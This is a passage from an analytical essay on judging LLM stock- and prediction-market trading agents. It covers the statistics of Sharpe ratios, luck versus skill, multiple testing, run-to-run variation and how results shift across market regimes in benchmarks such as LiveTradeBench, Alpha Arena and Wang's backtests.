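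Ren and colleagues accept the claim about design and recommend crediting an agent's performance to its design and signals as well as its model. They also describe a study in which more detailed instructions, written like those for a professional analyst, raised the Sharpe ratio for most portfolio sizes.

Prompts can have a large effect on trading without improving a model's judgment. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the average share of its portfolio in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points and its largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 percentage points. The model followed the instruction reliably, but it didn't choose better stocks. A requirement to hold 30% in cash at all times had similar effects. A leaderboard that rewarded small drawdowns would have ranked the agent higher because of the added instruction.

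### Trading results and general ability

If trading measured general reasoning, models that do well elsewhere should also trade well. Yu and colleagues compared how 21 models performed in LiveTradeBench with their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation between LMArena scores and returns was 0.054 for shares, which is practically no relationship, and −0.38 for Polymarket.

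They conclude that general ability doesn't translate into trading performance, possibly because trading requires different skills, such as adapting to new information or tolerating uncertainty. LMArena is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, because people may vote for answers they find clear or pleasant.

But the returns could also be too noisy to reveal a relationship. If the LMArena scores are accurate, the correlation one should expect to see is

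true correlation × √(share of the variation in returns that comes from skill).

If general ability completely determined trading skill, but skill accounted for only 5% of the variation in returns over 50 days, the expected correlation between ability and returns would be √0.05, or about 0.22. With 21 models, the 95% interval around the observed 0.054 runs from about −0.39 to 0.47, so even a perfect relationship between ability and skill could produce this result. The interval around −0.38 also includes zero.

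Noise is quite a plausible explanation for the differences between the models' returns on shares. All but one of those returns were between 1.8% and 6.1%, and in Wang's backtest, two runs of the same model over about a year differed by 5.2 points on average.

In LiveTradeBench, Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' Sharpe ratios in shares and on Polymarket, and take this to mean that each market needs its own strategy. Noise in either set of results would also produce a correlation near zero, so the comparison doesn't settle whether profit shows good reasoning. A better check would be to run the same models in the same market again and compare their alphas. If the same models did well both times, their results would reflect some lasting ability, whether or not it was the one LMArena measures.

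Yu and colleagues also report that models designed for step-by-step reasoning had no advantage. In share trading, however, OpenAI's o3 had the second-highest return of the 21 models, at 6.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model were near the bottom.

### Does acting late hurt?

To check whether their agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated each portfolio's return after replacing each day's holdings with those from a fixed number of days earlier, up to 16. The delay should reduce the return if the agents' decisions respond to useful news, but make no systematic difference if the decisions are random. Longer delays generally reduced returns, and Yu and colleagues concluded that the agents don't act randomly.

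The formula for the delayed return leaves out *k* days at each end of the test, so a longer delay also means fewer days of trading. The 21 models gained an average of 3.6% in shares over 50 days, or about 0.07% a day. A 16-day delay leaves 18 days, in which the same portfolios would have gained about 1.3% at that rate. The return would therefore be 2.3 percentage points lower even if old decisions were just as good as new ones.

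In shares, a two-day delay raised the return by 0.03 points. This gain is tiny, but the shorter period should have lowered the return by about 0.3 points, so the old portfolios did at least as well as the fresh ones.

The evidence from Polymarket is harder to dismiss. The models lost an average of 22.1% there, so leaving out days should have reduced their losses, but Yu and colleagues report that delays made results about 2% worse. Either the old positions were worse, or the calculation differed from the printed formula.

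Even so, the 21 models traded the same ten contracts over the same 50 days. If many of them bought a contract just before its price jumped, a delay would hurt them all at once. Something like this happened on October 17, when most of the models added to their bets on a ceasefire in Ukraine after news of President Zelenskyy's visit to the White House, and the price rose. Four days earlier, most had switched to the same side after other news and made nothing. The agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that the result would recur in another 50 days.

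A stronger test would score every delay on the same dates and repeat the comparison over several periods. That could rule out chance but still wouldn't show good reasoning, because a mechanical rule that buys whatever rose yesterday also makes non-random trades. On Polymarket, the agents that supposedly benefited from acting promptly lost more than a fifth of their money.

### Forecasts and portfolios in the M6 competition

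The link between forecasting and investing was weak in a large contest between people. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a live contest with $300,000 in prizes, which ran from March 2022 to early 2023 in twelve four-week rounds. It covered 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. In each round, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted a portfolio, which the organisers judged by its return divided by its volatility.

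Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 23.3% made better forecasts than a benchmark that gave each quintile a 20% chance, and 28.8% built better portfolios than a benchmark that held all 100 assets equally. The share that beat both benchmarks was 6.7%, which is what one would expect if the two results were independent (0.233 × 0.288 = 0.067).

Makridakis and colleagues found a slightly stronger link among the top teams, where forecasting rank accounted for about 10% of the variation in investment rank. But on average, the best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors made less accurate forecasts.

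One reason may be that some accurate forecasts don't help in choosing what to buy. Suppose a volatile stock is sure to finish in either the top or the bottom fifth, with equal chances. A team that gives 50% to each gets 0.20 on the competition's measure, where lower is better, while the benchmark gets 0.24. The team has forecast better than the benchmark but still doesn't know whether to buy the stock or short it.

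Only 26 of the 163 teams in M6 submitted something new in every round, and 39 never updated their first entry. A year is also too short to measure investment skill well, as Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge. There could therefore be a real link that the competition was too noisy to detect.

Contests also reward finishing first, which isn't the same as investing well. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) simulates a simplified version of the competition and finds that a team can substantially improve its chance of a top rank by adjusting its portfolio to the current standings, without forecasting any better. Suppose five of six models hold nearly the same technology shares and the sixth bets against those shares. If technology shares fall 40% of the time, the sixth model wins 40% of the contests, even if its bet loses money on average. If it had copied the others, it would have won about one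 contest in six.

### Is managing risk part of reasoning?

Advocates of trading tests can reply that this criticism defines reasoning too narrowly. *When Agents Trade* describes trading as a series of high-stakes decisions. On this view, deciding how much to bet and when to hold cash is part of reasoning under uncertainty, and a test without those decisions would leave out an important part of it. Ren and colleagues note that in AI-Trader, risk control made performance robust across markets.

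The reply has a lot of force, because bet sizes can matter more than picking the right side. Suppose a prediction market repeatedly offers contracts at $0.50 on events with a true probability of 60%. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for maximising long-run growth, a trader who believes the probability is *p* should stake this fraction of the account:

(*p* − price) / (1 − price).

Model A correctly estimates that each contract has a 60% chance of winning and stakes 20% of its account each time. Model B overconfidently estimates the chance at 80% and stakes 60%. Both start with $10,000, buy the same 50 contracts one after another, and win 30 of them. A ends with about $27,400 and B with about $146.

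The two models would score the same on a count of correct predictions, but their profits would reveal B's overconfidence. Ren and colleagues describe a test on prediction-market questions in which every leading model was overconfident too. They also report that in Alpha Arena, models' stated confidence did not track their performance.

Suppose model C also forecasts a 60% chance of winning, but is prompted to make large bets and stakes 60% of its balance each time. It too ends with $146, even though its forecasts are perfect. We therefore can't tell from the final balance whether a model misjudged the odds or followed bad instructions.

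Evaluators could tell B and C apart by asking for a probability with every order, much as M6 asked for both forecasts and portfolios. They could score the probabilities directly, then calculate what each model would have earned by betting on its forecasts under the same staking rule. The difference between this figure and the model's actual return would show how much its own bet sizes gained or lost.

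Judging those bet sizes also requires a stated goal. Wang's prompt gave the agents no trading style, so holding 43% in cash in 2026 wasn't necessarily a mistake. A retired investor might want that much cash, even if someone saving for 30 years might want almost none. Unless the instructions specify how much risk is acceptable, an evaluator who ranks agents by return is partly ranking them by how much risk they took.

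## How long does it take to tell skill from luck?

Judging a trading agent by its returns usually takes years, but most live contests have run for weeks. Even after an analyst subtracts every exposure from an agent's return, the remainder depends partly on luck. The analyst can calculate how large the effect of luck is likely to be.

### The error of a Sharpe ratio

The error in a measured Sharpe ratio has a simple formula. Suppose an agent's daily returns above the risk-free rate are independent, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Its true daily Sharpe ratio is *m*/*s*. Over *n* days, the average of these returns will typically differ from *m* by about *s*/√*n*. Dividing by *s* gives the error in the daily ratio, about 1/√*n*.

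A year has about 252 trading days. Over a year, the mean return grows 252 times but the standard deviation grows only √252 times, so analysts multiply the daily ratio by √252 to get the annual one. The error grows by the same factor, to

√252 × 1/√*n* = √(252/*n*) = 1/√*T*,

where *T* is the length of the test in years. The standard error is therefore 1 after one year and 0.5 after four years.

The agent from the earlier example earned 16% in a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. The 95% interval for its true ratio runs from about −1.4 to 2.6, so it could be an outstanding trader or one that will lose money steadily.

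This derivation doesn't account for the evaluator having to estimate the volatility too. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) gives formulas that do. For independent, normally distributed returns, the error of the daily ratio is √((1 + *d*²/2)/*n*), where *d* is the daily ratio. An annual ratio of 2 corresponds to a daily ratio of 0.126, so the extra term increases the error by just 0.4%.

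The simple formula fits real portfolios quite well. Wang estimated 95% intervals for the Sharpe ratios of 26 runs by resampling their returns, and the median width was 3.9. The formula gives a width of 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 for a one-year test.

Measuring returns more often doesn't help tell skill from luck. An evaluator who records an account's value every hour has more data points, but each hour's Sharpe ratio is smaller. The two effects cancel, leaving only the length of the test in the formula. Alpha Arena's models could trade every two or three minutes, but its first season lasted only 16 days. More frequent trading can help if it gives a skilled agent more independent bets, because that raises its true Sharpe ratio.

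### How many years a test needs

A Sharpe ratio divided by its standard error is *S*√*T*, which is the ordinary *t*-statistic for testing whether an average differs from zero. According to Pav (2021) in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, most practitioners seem not to know about this connection.

Suppose an evaluator accepts a 5% chance of mistaking an agent with a true ratio of zero for a good one. The measured ratio then has to be at least 1.64 standard errors above zero. For an agent to pass 80% of the time, its true ratio has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.49 in total. Setting *S* equal to 2.49/√*T* and solving for the time gives

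*T* = 6.2 / *S*².

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Halving the true ratio quadruples the time needed. Pav imagines a hedge fund whose investors run this test after one year. To have at least an even chance of passing, the manager needs a true ratio of 1.65 or more, which Pav considers very good.

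The next table applies the formula to tests from earlier sections. Its last column gives the true ratio an agent would need for an 80% chance of passing.

| Test | Length | Standard error | True ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 16 days | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| AI-Trader, US shares | 28 trading days | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| StockBench | 82 trading days | 1.8 | 4.4 |
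| Wang's backtest, one period | About a year | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| FINSABER | Up to 20 years | 0.2 | 0.6 |

After 50 days, an agent with a true ratio of 2 would have only a 23% chance of passing, compared with 5% for an agent with a ratio of zero. Failing such a test is therefore almost no evidence against a model.

Passing would not prove much about skill either, because an index fund would also pass eventually. Similarly, the standard error of alpha is roughly the volatility that exposures don't explain, divided by √*T*.

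In Wang's runs, which each covered about a year, the median standard error of alpha was 7.2% a year. With that error, an agent with a true alpha of 10% a year would need about three years for an 80% chance of a significant result. One with an alpha of 5% would need 13 years, and one with 2% would need 80. Most investors would welcome an extra 2% a year, but no test of this kind could confirm it while the model was still in use. The agents kept about half of their money in cash, so a fully invested agent would probably have a larger error and need longer.

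### Fifty days of LiveTradeBench

Yu and colleagues published a Sharpe ratio for each of the 21 models in LiveTradeBench. In share trading, the ratios ranged from 0.60 for the Qwen3 reasoning model to 2.64 for GPT-4.1. Over a 50-day test, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is √(252/50), or about 2.2. The 95% interval for the true ratio is therefore −1.8 to 7.0 for GPT-4.1 and −3.8 to 5.0 for the Qwen3 model, and each interval contains all 21 results.

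However, comparing these intervals understates how well the test can distinguish the models. The models traded the same 15 stocks on the same days, so they shared much of their luck. On October 10, for example, every model lost money. A bad day for the whole market lowers all the ratios without changing the ranking much, so the difference between two models' ratios is less noisy than either ratio alone.

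How much less depends on the correlation between their daily returns, ρ. If the two portfolios have similar Sharpe ratios, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(2(1 − ρ)/*T*).

The correlation is probably high because every model had to choose from the same few large companies and couldn't bet against any of them. Holding more cash barely lowers it, because a portfolio that always keeps a fifth of its money in cash still rises and falls on the same days.

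We estimate the standard error of the difference between two models' ratios from the ratios published by Yu and colleagues, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of models. It is about 1.0, less than half the standard error of a single ratio.

GPT-4.1's lead over the Qwen3 model was 2.04, or two standard errors, but this overstates its significance because the pair has the largest gap of the 210 pairs among 21 models. The lead should instead be compared with the expected gap between the best and worst of 21 equally skilled models. For normally distributed errors, that gap averages 3.78√((1 − ρ)/*T*). With a correlation of 0.9, it is 2.7, which is larger than the actual gap.

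| Assumed correlation | Standard error of a difference | Expected gap between best and worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The conclusion depends on the assumed correlation between the models' daily returns. At a correlation of 0.9 or less, equal skill easily explains the results. At 0.95, a gap of 2.04 is still unremarkable, but a test based on the spread of all 21 ratios is borderline significant. At 0.98, luck would be an unlikely explanation. Anyone with the daily returns could replace the assumed correlation with measured ones, which would also vary from pair to pair.

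Even a significant gap could come from exposure rather than better forecasts. When technology shares rallied in late August, GPT-4.1 wrote that it was increasing its holdings of AI and technology stocks.

Comparing models on the same days can still greatly reduce the data needed, which is another reason to run old and new models side by side. Suppose an evaluator picks two models in advance, and their true Sharpe ratios differ by 0.5. If their returns are uncorrelated, as they might be if the models traded in different years, the comparison needs about 50 years of data on each model for 80% power. If the correlation is 0.9, it needs about five years. For a difference of 1, it needs about 12 years with uncorrelated returns and about 15 months with a correlation of 0.9.

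### The best of many

Picking the most extreme pair out of 210 is an example of a more general problem. If evaluators test enough agents without skill, one of them will look good. With 21 independent agents, each of which has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²¹ = 66%.

The winner's expected score also rises with the number of attempts. In a one-year test of strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best of 10 should have a measured ratio of about 1.5, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. In a 50-day test, these figures are 2.2 times as large.

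Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. Instead of comparing the winner's ratio with zero, their method compares it with *S*₀, the ratio one should expect from the best of all the attempts if none had any skill. *S*₀ depends on the number of attempts and on how widely their results vary. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

Φ((*S* − *S*₀) / standard error),

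where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability using the normal distribution. Despite its name, the result is therefore a number between 0 and 1, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. The standard error also includes adjustments for returns that aren't normally distributed.

Suppose a developer tries 100 prompts in a one-year backtest, and the best one has a Sharpe ratio of 3. That ratio is three standard errors above zero, which would be very strong evidence of skill if the developer had tried only that prompt. With 100 attempts, *S*₀ is about 2.5 and the deflated ratio is Φ(0.5), or 0.69, which is only weak evidence.

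The correction requires an accurate count of the attempts, but Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. Investors therefore can't tell how far the results overstate a strategy's quality. The paper also shows that when markets have what it calls memory, an overfitted strategy's expected returns on new data can be negative rather than zero. For example, if prices tend to reverse after a large move, a strategy that closely fits the last move will tend to bet the wrong way on the next one.

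It can also be hard to know what counts as an attempt. One hundred prompts that lead to nearly the same trades amount to far fewer than 100 independent attempts. A researcher who tests one agent but tries several portfolio sizes, start dates and measures of risk has made more than one attempt.

Chen and Pu's stock-picking result from the previous section had a *t*-statistic of 2.46, which an agent without skill would reach about 0.7% of the time in a one-sided test. If they had chosen the best of up to seven independent attempts, the probability of a result this strong by luck would still be below 5%. Their larger portfolios included the same top-rated stocks, so trying those portfolios too would raise that probability less than independent attempts would. Selection is therefore a weaker objection to their result than the short period they tested.

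A live contest produces a winner even if all the entrants are equally skilled. In LiveTradeBench, the average Sharpe ratio in share trading was 1.43. If all 21 models were equally good and their returns had a correlation of 0.9, the winner's expected ratio would be about 2.8 by luck alone. The actual winner, GPT-4.1, had a ratio of 2.64.

People can also make an agent look skilled by choosing when to report its return. Suppose an agent's expected return is zero, and it has a 5% chance of finishing a contest up more than 10%. Its chance of being up 10% at some point during the contest is about twice as high, because an account that reaches that level is equally likely to finish above or below it. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% in Prediction Arena before it finished down 20.0%, so a report written in early February would have described a success.

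### When the same model gets different results

Luck comes from the LLM as well as the market, because LLMs choose their words partly at random and may make different trades when given the same information twice.

Wang ran the same models in the same periods with different random seeds, which fix some of the random choices in a run. Across 54 pairs of runs that differed only in the seed, returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. Repeating a run with the same seed on a slightly different version of the code changed the return by 5.4 points on average, so fixing the seed didn't make the results repeatable.

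In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst of Wang's six models were 8.7 points apart. That is larger than the typical gap between seeds, but it doesn't establish that the best model was better. A gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies that a single run typically lands about 4.6 points from its model's average, if the results are roughly normal. The best average, Claude Sonnet 4.6's, came from one run, and the worst, Llama 3.2 3B's, came from three. If both models vary by that much, the standard error of the difference is

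4.6 × √(1 + 1/3) = 5.3 points.

The gap is therefore only 1.6 standard errors, and that is before allowing for the fact that these were the extremes of six models.

*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) found similar variation in a different task. Agents were given data on futures contracts with the names and dates hidden, and asked to build a statistical model that predicts returns. Four Claude models attempted each of ten prompts five times. The prompts ranged from exact instructions to just "train a model which scores high".

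On seven of the ten prompts, the choice of LLM explained less than half of the variation in scores. With the most exact prompt, it explained 18%, and even that overstates the difference between the LLMs, because randomly assigning 20 results to four groups would explain 16% on average. The variation between runs of the same LLM didn't rise steadily as the prompts gave the agents more freedom.

On one prompt, though, which required the agents to use a particular machine-learning method, the choice of LLM explained 71% of the variation. The median correlation between predictions and the target was 0.115 for Opus 5.5 and 0.107 for Fable 5.1, compared with 0.056 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.061 for Haiku 4.5. Five runs per LLM were enough to detect a difference that large.

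Repeating runs reduces the luck that comes from the LLM but not from the market. A hundred runs over the same year would give a precise estimate of how a model tends to do in that year, which might be unusual. For example, 96% of the valid runs by Bencsik and colleagues' agents scored below zero on one stretch of data. In each of the four year-long periods that followed, 98% scored above zero. An evaluator with data from only the first period could have repeated the experiment many times and become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

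For the same reason, Wang's 91 runs contain less information than 91 independent tests would. The largest *t*-statistic for any run's alpha, ignoring its sign, was 1.79. In 91 independent tests of agents without skill, about seven should have reached that level by chance. One likely explanation is that the runs covered only 18 combinations of model and period, so many were near-repeats. To calculate the interval for the average alpha, Wang resampled these 18 combinations instead of the individual runs.

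### Fat tails, leverage and stale prices

The formula assumes that returns are independent and that extreme ones are rare enough to ignore. Neither is quite true in real markets.

Returns have fat tails, which means that very large moves happen more often than a normal distribution predicts. They can also be skewed, with large losses more common than large gains. Pav gives a version of the standard error that allows for both:

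√((1 − *gd* + (*k* + 2)*d*²/4) / *n*).

Here *d* is the daily Sharpe ratio, *g* is the skew and *k* is the excess kurtosis, which measures how fat the tails are. For a normal distribution, *g* and *k* are zero and the formula reduces to Lo's. For an agent with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1 (about 1.6 annualized), a skew of −1 and an excess kurtosis of 10, the standard error is only 6% larger than in the normal case.

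The evaluator has to estimate the skew and kurtosis from the same short record, which may not contain the rare loss that matters most. Suppose an agent keeps buying prediction-market contracts for $0.95 on unrelated events that each have a 94% chance of happening. It loses about 1% of its stake per contract on average, but it has a 54% chance of winning its first ten bets. If it does, its record will have ten similar gains with almost no volatility, and therefore a very high Sharpe ratio. No formula can detect the risk from those ten results alone, but an evaluator who looks at what the agent bought would see it immediately.

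Ignoring borrowing costs, leverage does not change the number of years needed to detect skill. If an agent doubles all its positions, its average return above the risk-free rate and its volatility both double, so its Sharpe ratio stays the same. A contest with 20 times leverage produces much larger gains and losses than one without it, but no more information about forecasting.

Leverage can even make a skilled trader lose money, as oversized bets did in the Kelly example. An account's long-run growth rate above the risk-free rate is approximately

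*SV* − *V*²/2,

where *S* is the Sharpe ratio and *V* is the annual volatility, written as a fraction. The second term arises because losses hurt more than equal gains help: an account that falls 50% and then rises 50% is down 25%. For a trader with a true ratio of 1, growth is fastest at a volatility of 100%, falls to zero at 200% and is negative beyond that.

High volatility had a similar effect in LiveTradeBench's Polymarket contest, even without borrowed money. DeepSeek-R1 had a positive Sharpe ratio of 0.14 but lost 13.2%, because its annual volatility was 143%. The approximation gives a loss of about 15% over 50 days. Whether the model appeared to have done well would therefore depend on whether it was ranked by return or by Sharpe ratio.

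The third problem is autocorrelation, where one day's return helps predict the next. Pav notes that if successive returns have a correlation of ν, the true standard error is about √((1 + ν)/(1 − ν)) times what the simple formula gives. With a correlation of 0.1, the error is 11% larger and the test takes 22% longer. A negative correlation shrinks the error and shortens the test.

Stale prices are one cause of overstated Sharpe ratios. Suppose a contract trades so rarely that half of each change in its value appears in the recorded price on the same day and half on the next. The average return is unchanged, but the recorded volatility is 29% too low, which overstates the Sharpe ratio by 41%. Lo found that autocorrelation in monthly returns could overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting for it could change the funds' rankings dramatically. Stale prices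 are unlikely to matter much for an agent that trades Apple and Microsoft, but they could matter a lot for one that holds obscure prediction contracts.

### What a short test can detect

Some traits show up quickly, especially how much risk an agent takes, because volatility is much easier to estimate than average return. If returns are normally distributed, the relative error of a volatility estimate from *n* daily returns is about 1/√(2*n*), or 10% after 50 days.

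LiveTradeBench may therefore have measured the models' risk better than their skill. In share trading, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest volatility, 12.9%, which was 41% above the lowest, DeepSeek-R1's 9.1%. If all 21 models had taken the same risk and their returns had a correlation of 0.9, the gap should have been only about 18%. Fat tails would widen that gap, but the result supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the models had distinct styles of managing a portfolio. For example, GPT-5 nearly always kept less than 10% of its money in cash, while Llama 4 Scout kept more than 20%.

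A short test can also reveal an agent that risks ruin. GPT-5 lost 59% in the 16 days of Alpha Arena's first season. An asset with an annual volatility of 60% typically moves by about 13% in that time, so the model was taking far more risk than someone who held such an asset. That one run is enough to show that nobody should trust this combination of model and harness with their savings, but not that GPT-5 forecasts coin prices worse than Qwen3 Max, which also used leverage and finished with a profit.

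Heavy losses across many accounts are stronger evidence. In season 1.5, the combined loss of the 32 accounts far exceeded the fall in technology shares. The number of accounts that lost money, 26, is weaker evidence than the size of the loss. If each account had an independent 50% chance of a loss, the chance of at least 26 losses would be about 1 in 3,700. But the accounts weren't independent, since they traded the same kind of shares in the same two weeks, and high volatility makes a loss more likely than a gain even for a trader with no disadvantage.

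A short test could also detect a very large advantage. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 6 would need only about 43 trading days for an 80% chance of a significant result. But a ratio that high is more likely to come from a leak or an unrealistic assumption about trades than from good judgment, so seeing one in a short test is a good reason to check the harness.

Measuring trading costs requires almost no statistics. If an agent starts with $10,000 and pays $800 in fees in a month, an evaluator can read that loss directly from its records, whatever the market did. The evaluator can also count rejected orders, broken position limits and trades that contradict the agent's own stated plan. Each of these can happen many times in a week, so a short contest may reveal a lot about whether an agent follows instructions long before it reveals whether the agent can pick stocks. Scoring probability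 forecasts separately also provides more data than a single account balance, although forecasts have their own sample-size problems.

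## Do results hold when market conditions change?

Returns mostly don't hold up when conditions change, and the evidence on rankings is mixed. A cautious agent falls behind in a rally and gets ahead in a decline, even if its judgment stays the same. The error formulas in the previous section don't account for this, because they assume that future returns will resemble those in the test, which is no longer true when market conditions change.

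### More days of the same market

Suppose agent A keeps all its money in an index fund, while agent B keeps half in the fund and half in cash that earns nothing. If the market rises 20% in one year and falls 20% in the next, A beats B by 10 percentage points in the first year and trails by 10 in the second. Their ranking reverses even though both have an alpha of zero and neither has forecast anything.

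A longer rally would only make A's win look more convincing. A's daily lead over B is half the market's return, so it has the same Sharpe ratio as the market. If the market rises 20% a year with 10% volatility, that ratio is 2, and the *t*-statistic of A's lead is 2 after one year and 4 after four years.

An evaluator who compared alphas would see that A and B are equally good. But alpha doesn't help if an agent's skill itself depends on the regime, as it might for an agent that is good at following trends and bad at noticing when they end. Suppose an agent's true Sharpe ratio varies between regimes with a standard deviation of τ, and a test covers *K* independent regimes of equal length over *T* years. The standard error of its long-run average ratio is then about

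√(τ²/*K* + 1/*T*).

Testing for more days shrinks only the second term. If τ is 1, four years in a single regime give an error of 1.1, compared with 0.5 from the simple formula. Extending the test to ten years in that regime reduces the error only to 1.05, while spreading the four years over four regimes reduces it to 0.7.

*CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for LLM portfolio managers, tested agents in only one market regime, from June 2025 to June 2026. During that year, the S&P 500 fund rose 27% and never fell more than 8.9% from a peak. Almost any portfolio of shares did well, and the agents with the highest returns took the most risk. Removing parts of an agent, such as its news feed or memory, made little difference. *CLQT* argues that these parts would help at market turning points. They might, but a test run during a year of steady gains can't show whether they do.

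*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that needs the same caution. Its system combines LLM analysts with a rule favouring stocks that have been rising. From March 11 to August 28, 2026, the system's simulated-money account gained 34.5%, while the S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. The test covered a single period of rising prices, which suits such a rule, and the account had a larger drawdown than the fund. The account also ran on fixed fallback rules, so its gain is not evidence about the LLMs.

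### A rally, a decline and a crash

Wang chose three periods that differed as much as possible. The table shows the average returns in the runs without company names.

| Model | 2026 rally | 2022 decline | 2020 crash and rebound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
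| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| All 56 stocks, equal amounts | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |

All six models trailed the index fund in 2026, but in 2022 they all beat it by at least 10 percentage points. On an average day in 2022, the agents had only 44% of their money in stocks. An investor who split 44% of their money equally among the 56 stocks and kept the rest in cash would have lost about 5.5%, or slightly less after earning interest on the cash. The agents lost 4.0% on average, so holding cash and the list of stocks explain nearly all of their lead over the index fund.

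In 2020, the agents sold during the crash and bought back too late. When the market peaked on February 19, they had 69% of their money in stocks. At the low on March 23, after the index fund had lost a third of its value, they had 14%. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they still had only 42%. Over the year, they averaged 49% in stocks and gained 8.8%. Keeping 49% in stocks all year, split equally among the 56 stocks, would have gained about 20%.

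Reading the news didn't lead the agents to sell any earlier. In Wang's comparison, agents with headlines lost 16.6% from peak to low, and those without lost 15.9%.

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the fund in 2020, and it did so by favouring growth stocks. The same strategy would have led to large losses in 2022, when the Nasdaq-100 fell by about a third.

The same prompt instruction helped under some market conditions and hurt under others. In a smaller study with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash. This raised its return by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020. With a 50% minimum, the changes were +24.3 and −24.8 points. An evaluator who tested only one of those years could have wrongly concluded that the instruction generally helps or generally hurts.

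The short-selling results show even more clearly that a statistically significant result from one year can reverse in another. When Wang let three models bet against stocks, the stocks they shorted in 2022 trailed the index fund by 1.1% over the next five days, with a *t*-statistic of 3.2. On its own, that result would suggest the models were skilled at finding weak companies. In 2020, however, the stocks they shorted beat the fund by 2.2%, with a *t*-statistic of 3.1, because the models placed their bets after the crash.

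These are only three periods, and the models may have recognised the two earlier ones even without names and dates. They still sold near the bottom in 2020, even if they remembered the rebound that followed.

### Do rankings carry over?

The order of the models in Wang's table also changed between periods. The rank correlation of their returns was −0.09 between 2026 and 2022, and 0.37 between 2026 and 2020. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so we can't tell from these figures whether the ranking depends on market conditions.

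Chen and colleagues found a similar change in rankings when they ran StockBench on a downturn (January to April 2025) and an upturn (May to August 2025). GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first, while Kimi K2's rank changed little. The researchers suggest that some models suit certain market conditions. However, GPT-OSS-120B's rise could be luck, because it was the least consistent model in their main test, where its return had a standard deviation of about 3.2 points between runs in the same market.

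All of their agents also trailed a passive portfolio in the downturn and beat it in the upturn, the opposite of Wang's pattern. So LLM agents don't always do better in falling markets. Their results depend on how much stock their harness and prompt lead them to hold.

Rankings of trading agents change even when the market regime stays the same. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) ranked a small fleet of agents every week and labelled each week's regime using information from the day before. The leader changed in four of the six pairs of consecutive weeks with the same label. If three or four agents were ranked at random, the leader would change about 71% of the time, so the previous week's winner had practically no advantage. To show that the regime affects rankings, a researcher would have to find that they change more between regimes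 than within them.

Another way to vary the conditions is to compare different markets in the same weeks. In LiveTradeBench, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between Sharpe ratios in shares and on Polymarket. The 95% interval is about −0.45 to 0.42. If skill explained 5% of the variation in Sharpe ratios in each market, the expected correlation would be only 0.05, even if skill transferred perfectly.

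Volatility is easier to measure than skill, so it offers a better check on whether a model behaves consistently. Yu and colleagues report that models kept similar styles in both markets, but the paper's volatility figures don't support this. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model had the least volatile portfolios in shares and the most volatile on Polymarket. A model that trades cautiously in one market may therefore take large risks in another.

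The order of the models in *AI-Trader* was quite stable across markets. The rank correlation of their returns was 0.94 between US shares and crypto, 0.77 between US and Chinese shares, and 0.66 between Chinese shares and crypto. *AI-Trader* nevertheless concludes that performance doesn't transfer between markets, and suggests that its models did better against the index in US shares than in Chinese ones because the US market is more liquid and less exposed to policy.

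Random orderings of six models would produce a correlation of 0.94 or higher only about once in 120 tries. Those odds overstate the evidence somewhat, because 0.94 is the highest of three correlations and the tests were short and partly overlapped. Still, it is the best evidence from these contests that something about the models persisted from one market to another. That could be a habit, such as how readily each model holds cash, rather than better forecasting.

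### Markets that learn from their participants

So far, the market has changed for its own reasons. It also changes because people trade in it, and profitable strategies attract imitators.

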